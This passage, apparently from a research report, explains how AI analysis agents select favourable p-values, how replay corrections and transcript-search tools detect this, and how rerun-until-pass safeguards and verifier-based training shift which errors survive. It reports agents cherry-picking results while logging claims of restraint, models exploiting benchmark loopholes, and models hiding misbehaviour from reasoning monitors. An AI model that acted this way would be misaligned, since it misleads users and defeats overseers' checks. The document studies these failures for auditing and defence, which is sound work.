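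Someone who saw only the first report could not tell these rules apart. Picking the most negative of 108 results needs little correction here, though it sounds like the worst rule, because a different regression usually had the most negative result in both groups of samples. The last rule needs a large correction because it keeps the regression almost only when the result is welcome.

The harder test used the simulated job programme described earlier, where GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 98% of usable datasets although none existed. The agent chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of favourable samples and 0.31% of unfavourable ones, and the median multiplier was 19. After correction, 5 of the 99 datasets (5.1%) still had a significant result, close to the 5% that a valid test should give. With so few datasets, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%.

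The researchers then used real data from three published experiments, on a workplace wellness programme, financial information for mothers, and ethical shopping. They shuffled who had received the treatment, or invented a treatment that nobody had received, so that any effect would be false. The agent reported a significant result in 97% of these 102 datasets, and the result was still significant after the correction in 5.9%.

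The correction also discards some real findings. In another set of simulations, the programme did raise employment, and the researchers compared several ways of detecting the increase.

| True rise in employment | Test chosen in advance | Agent's chosen analysis, run on new data | Replay test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 percentage points | 78.8% | 67.9% | 49.5% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99.0% | 98.0% | 87.9% |

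The replay test missed the smaller effect in half of the datasets, partly because the agent reported an outcome that the programme did not change in 12 of 99 cases, and partly because the same data were used to choose an analysis and to test it. A result that fails the replay test may therefore still be real, and someone who can collect new data will usually learn more by running the agent's analysis on them. The hospital can wait for next quarter's discharges, but a historian, or an economist studying a law that changed once, often has no way to get new data.

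Replays are also expensive. The 5.1% figure required 640 replays for each reported result. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid for a different agent, checking one p-value would cost about $1,075. Even with 640 replays, the agent never chose its original analysis again in 19 of the 99 null datasets, so there was nothing to estimate. The method counts such results as not significant.

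### What replay found in real data

Replay can contradict an agent's own account, as it did in the think-tank request described earlier, where GPT-6-Luna picked the clearest of six negative estimates on immigration and welfare. While running the other regressions, the agent wrote in its log that they were a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". Gunsilius and colleagues replayed the agent 1,000 times on samples of 16 of the 46 countries. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. This gave a multiplier of 2.4, which raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. A monitor reading the log would have found a sensible statement of restraint, and the agent may have meant it. The finding also survived the correction, so evidence of selection does not by itself make a result false.

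In a second case, the researchers gave agents data from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, who surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The researchers asked each agent for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. GPT-6-Luna reported that employment had risen, with a p-value of 0.025. It chose that analysis in 12.6% of favourable samples and 7.2% of the others, and accounting for this difference raises the p-value to 0.043.

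Two stronger models reviewed the individual analyses from those replays without seeing the estimates or p-values, and between them passed 99.5% as methodologically sound. A per-call monitor would have approved nearly every run. Yet the agents chose each of the main ways to measure employment at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result as when it did not.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00 on the same data. It usually declined to lead with the most compelling result, and on the full data it explained that picking the smallest p-value from about thirty would overstate the evidence. It sometimes recognised the famous study, but disguising the data barely changed the multiplier. But on the simulated job programme, it reported a significant effect in 74% of datasets where none existed, so an operator has to test the agent on the task it will actually do.

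### Why not count the tests?

Agents often correct their own p-values for the number of tests they ran, which requires no extra resources. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The replay correction for the same agent gave 0.053.

The agent's count is unreliable because it depends on the data. GPT-6.1-Sol counted between 6 and 194 tests on different samples. A proper count would include every analysis the agent might have reported if the results had been different, but no single run contains all of those. Relying on the count can also be too strict, because it includes tests that had little influence on the choice. In 49 simulated trials with a real effect, where GPT-6.1-Sol had reported the same analysis each time, 30 of the 49 findings survived in the reports as written, while 39 survived under a correction based on how the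 agent selects.

Even when an agent corrects a finding, readers may not see the correction. On the null job-programme data, four agents corrected between 58% and 100% of their significant findings somewhere in the report, but none returned the corrected number as the headline p-value.

### What the correction assumes

Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the agent's code implements its description and that the agent correctly judges which analyses match. They call this assumption "trust your agent". If the agent is weak, they suggest having a stronger model check the matches, as they did with the minimum-wage data.

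The prompt must also stay fixed, and whoever writes it must not have seen the results. If a researcher reads the first answer, rewrites the request and tries again, replaying the final prompt measures the agent's part of the search but not the researcher's.

The correction also assumes stable selection, meaning that the agent's preference for favourable results is at least as strong on the small samples as on the full data. If the preference is weaker on the small samples, the correction will be too small. The assumption can fail because a moderate effect that is clear among 2,000 participants may be invisible among 200. An agent that would have switched to another outcome because of such an effect will then choose differently in the replays. More replays give a more precise measure of the agent's behaviour on small samples but do not fix the mismatch.

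The method also requires the agent to return to the same analysis often enough to count, which is unlikely when the request is "find me something interesting." The original test must be one that would have been valid if chosen in advance. The sampled units must be independent, so the method does not cover time series.

If the agent is uncooperative, the first assumption to fail is that it reports truthfully. In the worked example, false claims of a match that raised a0 from 0.3% to 10% would bring the corrected p-value back down from 0.51 to 0.03. A separate reviewer who compares the code could catch many of these false claims. The assumption of stable selection would also fail if the agent recognised a replay and behaved better during it. The operator is responsible for keeping the prompt fixed, and an uncooperative operator could give the auditor a different prompt from the one it used.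 Replay is therefore much better suited to detecting unintended selection effects than deliberately hidden ones.

### Tools that search transcripts

Pool comparison can require labels for thousands of outputs. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, faced a similar problem when it looked for cheating in its evaluations. It used AI reviewers because people could not have read every transcript.

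Several tools do this kind of work. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, turns a plain-language question into a precise rubric, then finds and counts the transcripts that fit it. Meridian Labs' Inspect Scout runs scanners over thousands of transcripts, including those of several agents working together. A scanner can be a text pattern or a prompt to a language model, and users can check its accuracy against human labels. AISI, which worked with Meridian Labs on the tool, notes that transcripts can show whether a model misreports its progress or omits important information.

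Dubois and colleagues built a scanner for refusals as an example. They first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed refusals that were worded differently. They then gave a model definitions of four kinds of response, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. Early versions sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading it. The researchers advise checking a sample of the transcripts that a scanner did not flag, to find out what it misses. A scanner for flattery would need the same refinement and checking, and even a good one would only label the candidates. The auditor would still have to group them by request and compare the ones shown with the rest. *Transect* (2026) describes a newer tool that lays out the events in each run on a timeline, and cautions that organising the evidence does not make a few observations statistically sufficient.

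These tools find what someone has thought to ask about. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a coding test in which agents could copy the correct answer from the project's version history. When shown such a step, Claude Opus 4.6 called it a routine part of the investigation. It recognised the problem only after reading a report that described it.

Hodoscope, the researchers' own tool, compares groups of transcripts. It splits each transcript into single actions, has a model summarise each action in general terms, and places similar summaries near each other on a map. It then highlights areas where one group's actions are much denser than the others'. A person reads a few examples from each area and decides whether they matter. On Commit0, another coding benchmark, the map showed a distinctive cluster of actions in which one model, MiniMax-M2.5, read the version history.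 Nobody had reported that loophole. After the benchmark's maintainers closed it, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Across three tests, reviewers following Hodoscope's suggested order would reach a confirmed problem after about four actions or fewer, 6 to 23 times sooner than by reading at random.

Zhong and colleagues used the tool to compare different models, or one model on different tasks. It could also compare the shown and rejected candidates in a stored pool. This might reveal that a selector favours confident wording or a particular brand before anyone has thought to test for it, though nobody appears to have tried. It would probably miss a bias that affects only a handful of requests, because rare behaviour may not form a visible cluster.

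### Choosing the property to test

With all of these methods, the auditor must still decide what counts as misleading. A comparison of flattery rates will not detect a selector that favours summaries with encouraging emphasis, and the replay correction applies to p-values, so it can't be used on a business plan. Hodoscope can help find properties to test, but the auditor still has to choose which groups to compare and judge which differences are harmful, because a selector that favours clear writing will also produce a highlighted area.

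An auditor who tests every property becomes a selection step too. Someone who compares twenty unrelated properties at the 5% level will probably find at least one significant gap even if the selector is fair, and reporting that gap alone would mislead readers just as the Friday finding misled the manager. The auditor can avoid this by searching for suspicious properties in half of the requests, writing down the ones to test, and measuring them in the other half. In the flattery example, that would leave 200 requests for the test, and a six-point gap would still be about 2.3 standard errors.

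## Whether safeguards that rerun the model create selection effects

A per-call monitor becomes a selection step when software uses its result to decide what the user sees. In one common safeguard, a check screens each output before the user sees it. If the check flags the output, the software discards it and runs the model again on the same input. The user gets the first output that passes. The chatbot that reviews business plans might use such a check for flattery, so that the shop owner never sees a flagged review.

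Rerunning the model when a check rejects its output usually reduces the number of bad outputs. It also changes which kinds of bad output remain, because the ones that reach the user are the ones the check missed. The user normally doesn't know that the rejected drafts existed.

### The pass-rate rule

Sort everything the model might produce for a request into classes, such as honest reviews and flattering ones. Let q be a class's share of the outputs, r the share of that class that passes the check, and R the average pass rate across all outputs. The first draft belongs to the class and passes with probability qr. With probability 1 − R the draft fails, and the model runs again with the same odds. Adding up the attempts gives the class's share of what users see:

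qr × (1 + (1 − R) + (1 − R)² + …) = q × r/R

Each class's share is therefore multiplied by its pass rate divided by the average pass rate. This is the covariance rule from earlier, with the pass rate as the weight.

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's outputs are bad, half of them obviously and half subtly. A check passes 5% of the obviously bad outputs, 60% of the subtly bad ones, and 95% of the good ones, so it passes about 92% of all outputs.

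| Class | Share of outputs produced | Pass rate | Share of outputs shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 95% | 95% | 98.2% |
| Obviously bad | 2.5% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Subtly bad | 2.5% | 60% | 1.6% |

Bad outputs fall from 5% to about 1.8%, but roughly nine in ten of those that remain are subtle, compared with half before, which makes later checks less effective. A second check with the same pass rates would catch about 68% of the bad outputs the model produces, but only 44% of those that got past the first check, even if the two checks make independent errors within each class.

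Subtle outputs became rarer in this example because good outputs passed even more often. With a stricter check that passes only half of the good outputs and passes bad ones at the same rates as before, subtle outputs grow from 2.5% to 3.1% of what users see. The total share of bad outputs still falls, to 3.3%. The total can also rise if the check passes bad outputs more often than good ones. Suppose 10% of reviews flatter the shop owner, and a check for "helpful tone" passes 90% of those and 70% of honest corrections. Flattery then rises to 12.5% of the reviews users see.

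A safeguard that reruns the model can also mislead people when every output is accurate. Suppose the hospital's assistant analyses one randomly chosen variable per run, and a quality check rejects any report without a clear finding because managers consider those unhelpful. If no variable has a real link to readmission, about 5% of runs will still produce a p-value below 0.05. The software reruns the assistant until a report passes, which takes twenty runs on average, so every report that reaches a manager describes a link that arose by chance.

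No class's share can grow by more than a factor of 1/R, because no pass rate exceeds 100%. This factor is also the average number of attempts per request, so an operator can estimate the worst case from retry counts alone. With the flattery check in the table, no class's share could grow by more than 9%. In the hospital example, the limit is a factor of twenty, and chance findings reach it by rising from 5% to 100%.

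### Rerunning or stopping

After a flag, the software could stop and tell the user that it has no answer instead of rerunning the model. If the requests are alike, the share of bad outputs among those that users receive is the same under both policies, but users receive fewer outputs when the software stops.

Suppose only 10% of outputs pass, and 3% of those that pass are bad. For 1,000 requests, stopping after one draft releases 100 outputs, of which 3 are bad. Rerunning until an output passes releases 1,000, of which 30 are bad. Rerunning therefore releases ten times as many outputs, both good and bad. When 92% pass, it releases only about 9% more.

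Most software sets a limit on attempts, which gives results in between. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, works through a case where a model is right 20% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The average pass rate R is then 22%. With at most n attempts, the user gets a wrong answer with probability

(0.8 × 0.05 / R) × (1 − (1 − R)ⁿ)

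| Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4% | 78% |
| 3 | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| 10 | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| No limit | 82% | 18% | 0% |

About 82% of the returned answers are right in every row. Each attempt has an 18% chance of returning a right answer and a 4% chance of returning a wrong one, so an attempt is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than 4.5 times as much harm as a right one does good, compared with returning no answer. This applies to the first attempt as well as to later ones.

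A flag can also be accurate without justifying a retry. In an experiment in *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong, and the software replaced every flagged answer with a new attempt. Only 58 of the wrong answers became right, because the model usually failed again, and 50 of the 67 right answers became wrong, for a net gain of eight right answers. At these rates, at least 86% of a detector's flags must be correct for automatic replacement to help, and 88% of this detector's were. Stopping at the flag instead of retrying would have withheld all 473 wrong answers, along with the 67 right ones.

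### Hard requests and false positives

The pass-rate rule holds separately for each request, and real requests vary in difficulty. An operator who applies the rule to an average over easy and hard requests will underestimate the harm.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 requests are easy, and the model gets 90% of them right on each attempt. The other 200 are hard, and it gets only 2% right. The check passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. With one attempt each, users receive about 752 answers, of which 28 (3.7%) are wrong. With unlimited attempts, users receive 1,000 answers, of which about 175 (17.5%) are wrong. Of the 248 answers gained by rerunning, 101 are right and 147 are wrong. Most easy requests pass on the first attempt, so the reruns go mainly to hard requests, where a passing answer is usually a mistake that the check missed.

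Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in an early study of coding models. They drew 200 programs for each task in a standard benchmark, checked them with the benchmark's basic tests, and then used a much larger set of tests to find which passing programs were wrong. The share of false positives (wrong programs that passed) rose with the number of attempts. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing cost nothing. Emadi's formula can't produce such a limit because it assumes that every attempt has the same odds.

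The models in that study are obsolete, but a later study found the same trend. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts re-examine mathematical solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted, and grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce an accepted solution.

| Attempts needed | False positives according to human experts | According to the stricter of two AI judges |
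|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24% |

Among answers that passed the same check, those that took many attempts were therefore less trustworthy than those that passed early. The AI judges found the same trend but reported far fewer false positives than the experts did, so an operator who used an AI judge to measure this problem would have greatly underestimated it.

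The problem can persist with better models. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on the same coding benchmark and found that the wrong programs of stronger models were more likely to pass the basic tests. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models had more false positives among their passing programs, because a weak model writes so many wrong programs that even the small fraction that pass can outnumber its right ones. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them are subtle, so an operator should measure the check's errors again after changing the model.

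### The accuracy ceiling

Iyengar derives a limit on what rerunning can achieve with an imperfect check. Let p be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that pass, and f the share of wrong ones that pass. However many attempts the software makes on a request, the chance that the user gets a right answer cannot exceed

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

This is the pass-rate rule applied to right answers. In Emadi's example, the ceiling is 82%. More attempts bring the result closer to the ceiling but don't raise it. Only a better model or a better check can do that. The derivation assumes that attempts at the same request are independent, and near-duplicate answers would break that assumption.

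Watts and Sokol's *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* seems to offer a way around the ceiling. The framework has several AI checkers vote on each draft and reruns the model until enough of them approve. Watts and Sokol prove that, under one condition, the failure rate falls exponentially as the operator does more checking.

The first test of the scheme measured sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini, an old model, solved a maths problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave a wrong final answer in 62 of 100 trials. When four of six checkers had to approve an answer, 15.6% of the released answers were wrong. This took 2.4 drafts per answer and cost 6.6 times as much as a single unchecked draft. In a second test, a customer-service bot had to keep a passcode secret, and the scheme cut disclosures from 22% to 3.2%.

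Iyengar's ceiling is compatible with Watts and Sokol's scheme because the ceiling applies when attempts are added under a fixed check, while the scheme changes the check by adding votes. How much the extra votes can achieve depends on whether the checkers make separate mistakes or share them.

In the first example, 60% of subtle outputs pass. Twenty checkers might judge independently, each with a 60% chance of approving any subtle output and a 95% chance of approving any good one. If an output needs seventeen approvals, 98% of good outputs pass but only 1.6% of subtle ones do, and about 1 in 2,300 shown outputs is bad. But it might instead be that 60% of subtle outputs fool every checker and the other 40% fool none, with every other kind of output also passing either all the checkers or none. Twenty votes would then give the same result as one, and 1.8% of shown outputs would still be bad.

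Watts and Sokol need the output with the highest approval rate to be safe. This matters because, under the pass-rate rule, a class with the highest pass rate can never shrink, since its pass rate is at least as high as the average. If one output in 10,000 is bad and is approved more often than any good output, no number of checkers and no threshold can bring the failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

Watts and Sokol found that the condition held in both of their tests, but they acknowledge that nobody can guarantee it when the number of possible outputs is enormous. By their more cautious estimate, the failure rate on the maths problem reaches one in a trillion at about 109 times the original cost. They extrapolated that figure from a small sample of outputs, which would probably not include a persuasive mistake that occurs once in 10,000 drafts.

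Iyengar's data show that checkers often share mistakes. On a set of competition maths problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Using nine votes from randomly chosen judges, rather than one, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Acceptance of right answers rose too, and the average ceiling stayed at about 72%. But on a set of difficult science questions, nine votes raised the average ceiling from 57% to 64%. An operator therefore has to measure how much combining votes helps on the task in question.

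Requiring many approvals also selects among good outputs. Suppose half of a model's summaries of a medical trial are encouraging, half are cautious, and all are accurate. Each checker approves 95% of the encouraging ones and 85% of the cautious ones. With one checker, 53% of the summaries that patients see are encouraging. If eighteen of twenty checkers must approve, 70% are, because requiring more approvals amplifies the small difference in approval rates.

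### The first to pass or the highest score

A safeguard that releases the first passing output selects differently from best-of-N, even with the same scorer. An output only has to clear the pass mark, so allowing more attempts does not change the mix of outputs released for a given request. In best-of-N, adding candidates shifts the choice towards the highest scores.

In the earlier example of polished falsehoods, a pass mark that excludes the clumsy falsehoods leaves the 70% of answers that were accurate and the 2% that were polished falsehoods. The first passing answer is then false 2.8% of the time, however many attempts it takes, whereas the highest-scoring of fifty answers is false 64% of the time.

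Best-of-N does better when the scorer's top-ranked answers are especially reliable. Using one public scoring system, Iyengar found that best-of-N did better on competition maths problems but worse on science questions. The highest-scoring maths answers were right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers that AI judges had accepted. The highest-scoring science answers were right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for answers accepted by a single judge. A safeguard that passes outputs above a threshold can also gradually turn into best-of-N if its developer keeps raising the threshold.

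### Training on accepted outputs

Rerunning the model changes what users see without changing the model itself. Some developers also train the model on the outputs that pass. Selection then changes what the model is likely to produce on every later call, and the effect can compound.

If each round of training reproduced exactly the mix of outputs that passed, the pass-rate rule would apply again in every round. Suppose 0.1% of outputs at the start are bad and always pass, while the rest are good and pass 95% of the time. One round would barely change the mix, but after a hundred rounds about 14% of outputs would be bad.

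*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common method of reinforcement learning in similar terms and compares it to natural selection. In the paper's model, whichever kind of output the check passes at a higher rate, good or bad, takes over. Noise in the check affects how fast this happens but not which kind takes over. In experiments with a small coding model and artificially added errors, accuracy rose or fell as predicted. However, the basic result assumes that all bad outputs are equally likely to pass, so it doesn't cover the case where a check is good on average but favours a particular kind of mistake.

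Ordinary software tests make this kind of error, because a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks. One copy earned rewards by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing about a hundred extra tests per task. The original tests often let wrong programs earn rewards. An audit of 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones found real bugs in nearly half.

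The damage was still small. On new tasks, the two copies ended 0.2 percentage points apart, and the share of rewarded mistakes did not grow over 400 training steps. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, so training seems to have selected existing errors without teaching new ones. The pass-rate rule may explain why the share did not grow, since correct programs also passed the original tests almost every time and the wrong ones had no advantage over them. The result covers short training runs on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang does not extend it to larger models.

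Rao and colleagues found that sampling more solutions per problem to build training data slightly lowered a model's maths scores. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions, drawing either two or sixteen attempts per problem. Sixteen attempts produced three times as many training pairs, but the model averaged 20.7 on five maths benchmarks, compared with 21.7 for two attempts. The extra pairs came from harder problems, where accepted solutions were more often wrong.

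Repeated training may make this worse. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models a system that generates results, checks them, keeps those that pass and retrains on them. Suppose half its outputs are invalid and 1% of those pass, while 90% of valid new results pass. If one output in a hundred is a valid new result, about 36% of the additions to its collection are invalid. Once the easy discoveries are gone and only one output in a thousand is valid and new, 85% of the additions are invalid, even though the check has not changed. The model can also become stuck on whatever it accepted early, unless each round of training keeps it close to a fixed starting point. These results are theoretical, but the rise in invalid additions follows from the same arithmetic as the hard requests above.

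Training that rewards a model for passing a monitor that reads its reasoning creates a further risk. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that after such training, a model can still misbehave but leave fewer signs of it in its reasoning for the monitor to detect.

### What resampling gains

Rerunning is well justified when the check passes good outputs much more often than bad ones and the model can do better on another attempt. Both were true in the sycophancy test, where rerunning and voting removed about three-quarters of the failures. Users also lose good outputs when software applies a check without a retry. In Iyengar's data on a coding agent, filtering single attempts through an AI verifier cut the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and the agent could not try again. A strict verifier became worthwhile when the agent had several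 attempts.

Repeated runs also provide information that one run can't. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran AI agents repeatedly on simulated office tasks and compared the databases before and after to find harmful changes that the agents had no authority to make. Across nine models, no task led to damage on every run. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage in the development tests, a single run missed the problem 80% of the time on average. The most capable model caused damage on only one task, in 16% of runs, so one run would miss that fault 84% of the time and ten runs would miss it about 17% of the time.

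Disagreement between runs is therefore a reason to look more closely at a request. If a chatbot corrects the shop owner's sales figure in three drafts and accepts it in five, the operator learns that the model is unreliable on this plan, whichever draft passes the check. Software that keeps only the passing draft loses that information. Reruns also have to happen before an output takes effect, since discarding the record of an agent's run doesn't restore a file the agent deleted.

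### What to keep

An operator who reruns the model should record the check's result on each first draft. Users see only outputs that passed the check, so the flag rate on those outputs is always zero, even if the model gets worse. Suppose an update raises the share of bad drafts in the first example from 5% to 20%, with half of them still subtle. Bad outputs would then make up 7.9% of what users see, up from 1.8%. The flag rate on first drafts would rise from 8% to 17.5%, which an operator could notice within a day.

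The retry count should be kept with each answer, because an answer that passed on the seventh attempt deserves less trust than one that passed on the first. A high count can also be a reason to stop or pass the request to a person. Some evaluations of AI agents strictly limit retries. *SWE-PolyVision* (2026) allows a retry only after a technical fault, never because the agent's patch was wrong, and archives both records. *CheckerBench* (2026) keeps the first valid verdict from its AI judge and counts a low score as a failure, "not a reason to ask again". A product that reruns after bad outputs can't follow those rules, but its log can include the reason for each retry, as in the earlier Friday record.

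The rejected drafts show what the check removes, which the operator can't learn from the passing ones. In the first example, 58% of the rejected drafts are good, because good drafts are so common. If people label a random sample of both rejected and passing drafts, the operator can estimate how often each class passes. For the shop owner's chatbot, the labels might show that the check for "helpful tone" has been discarding honest corrections.
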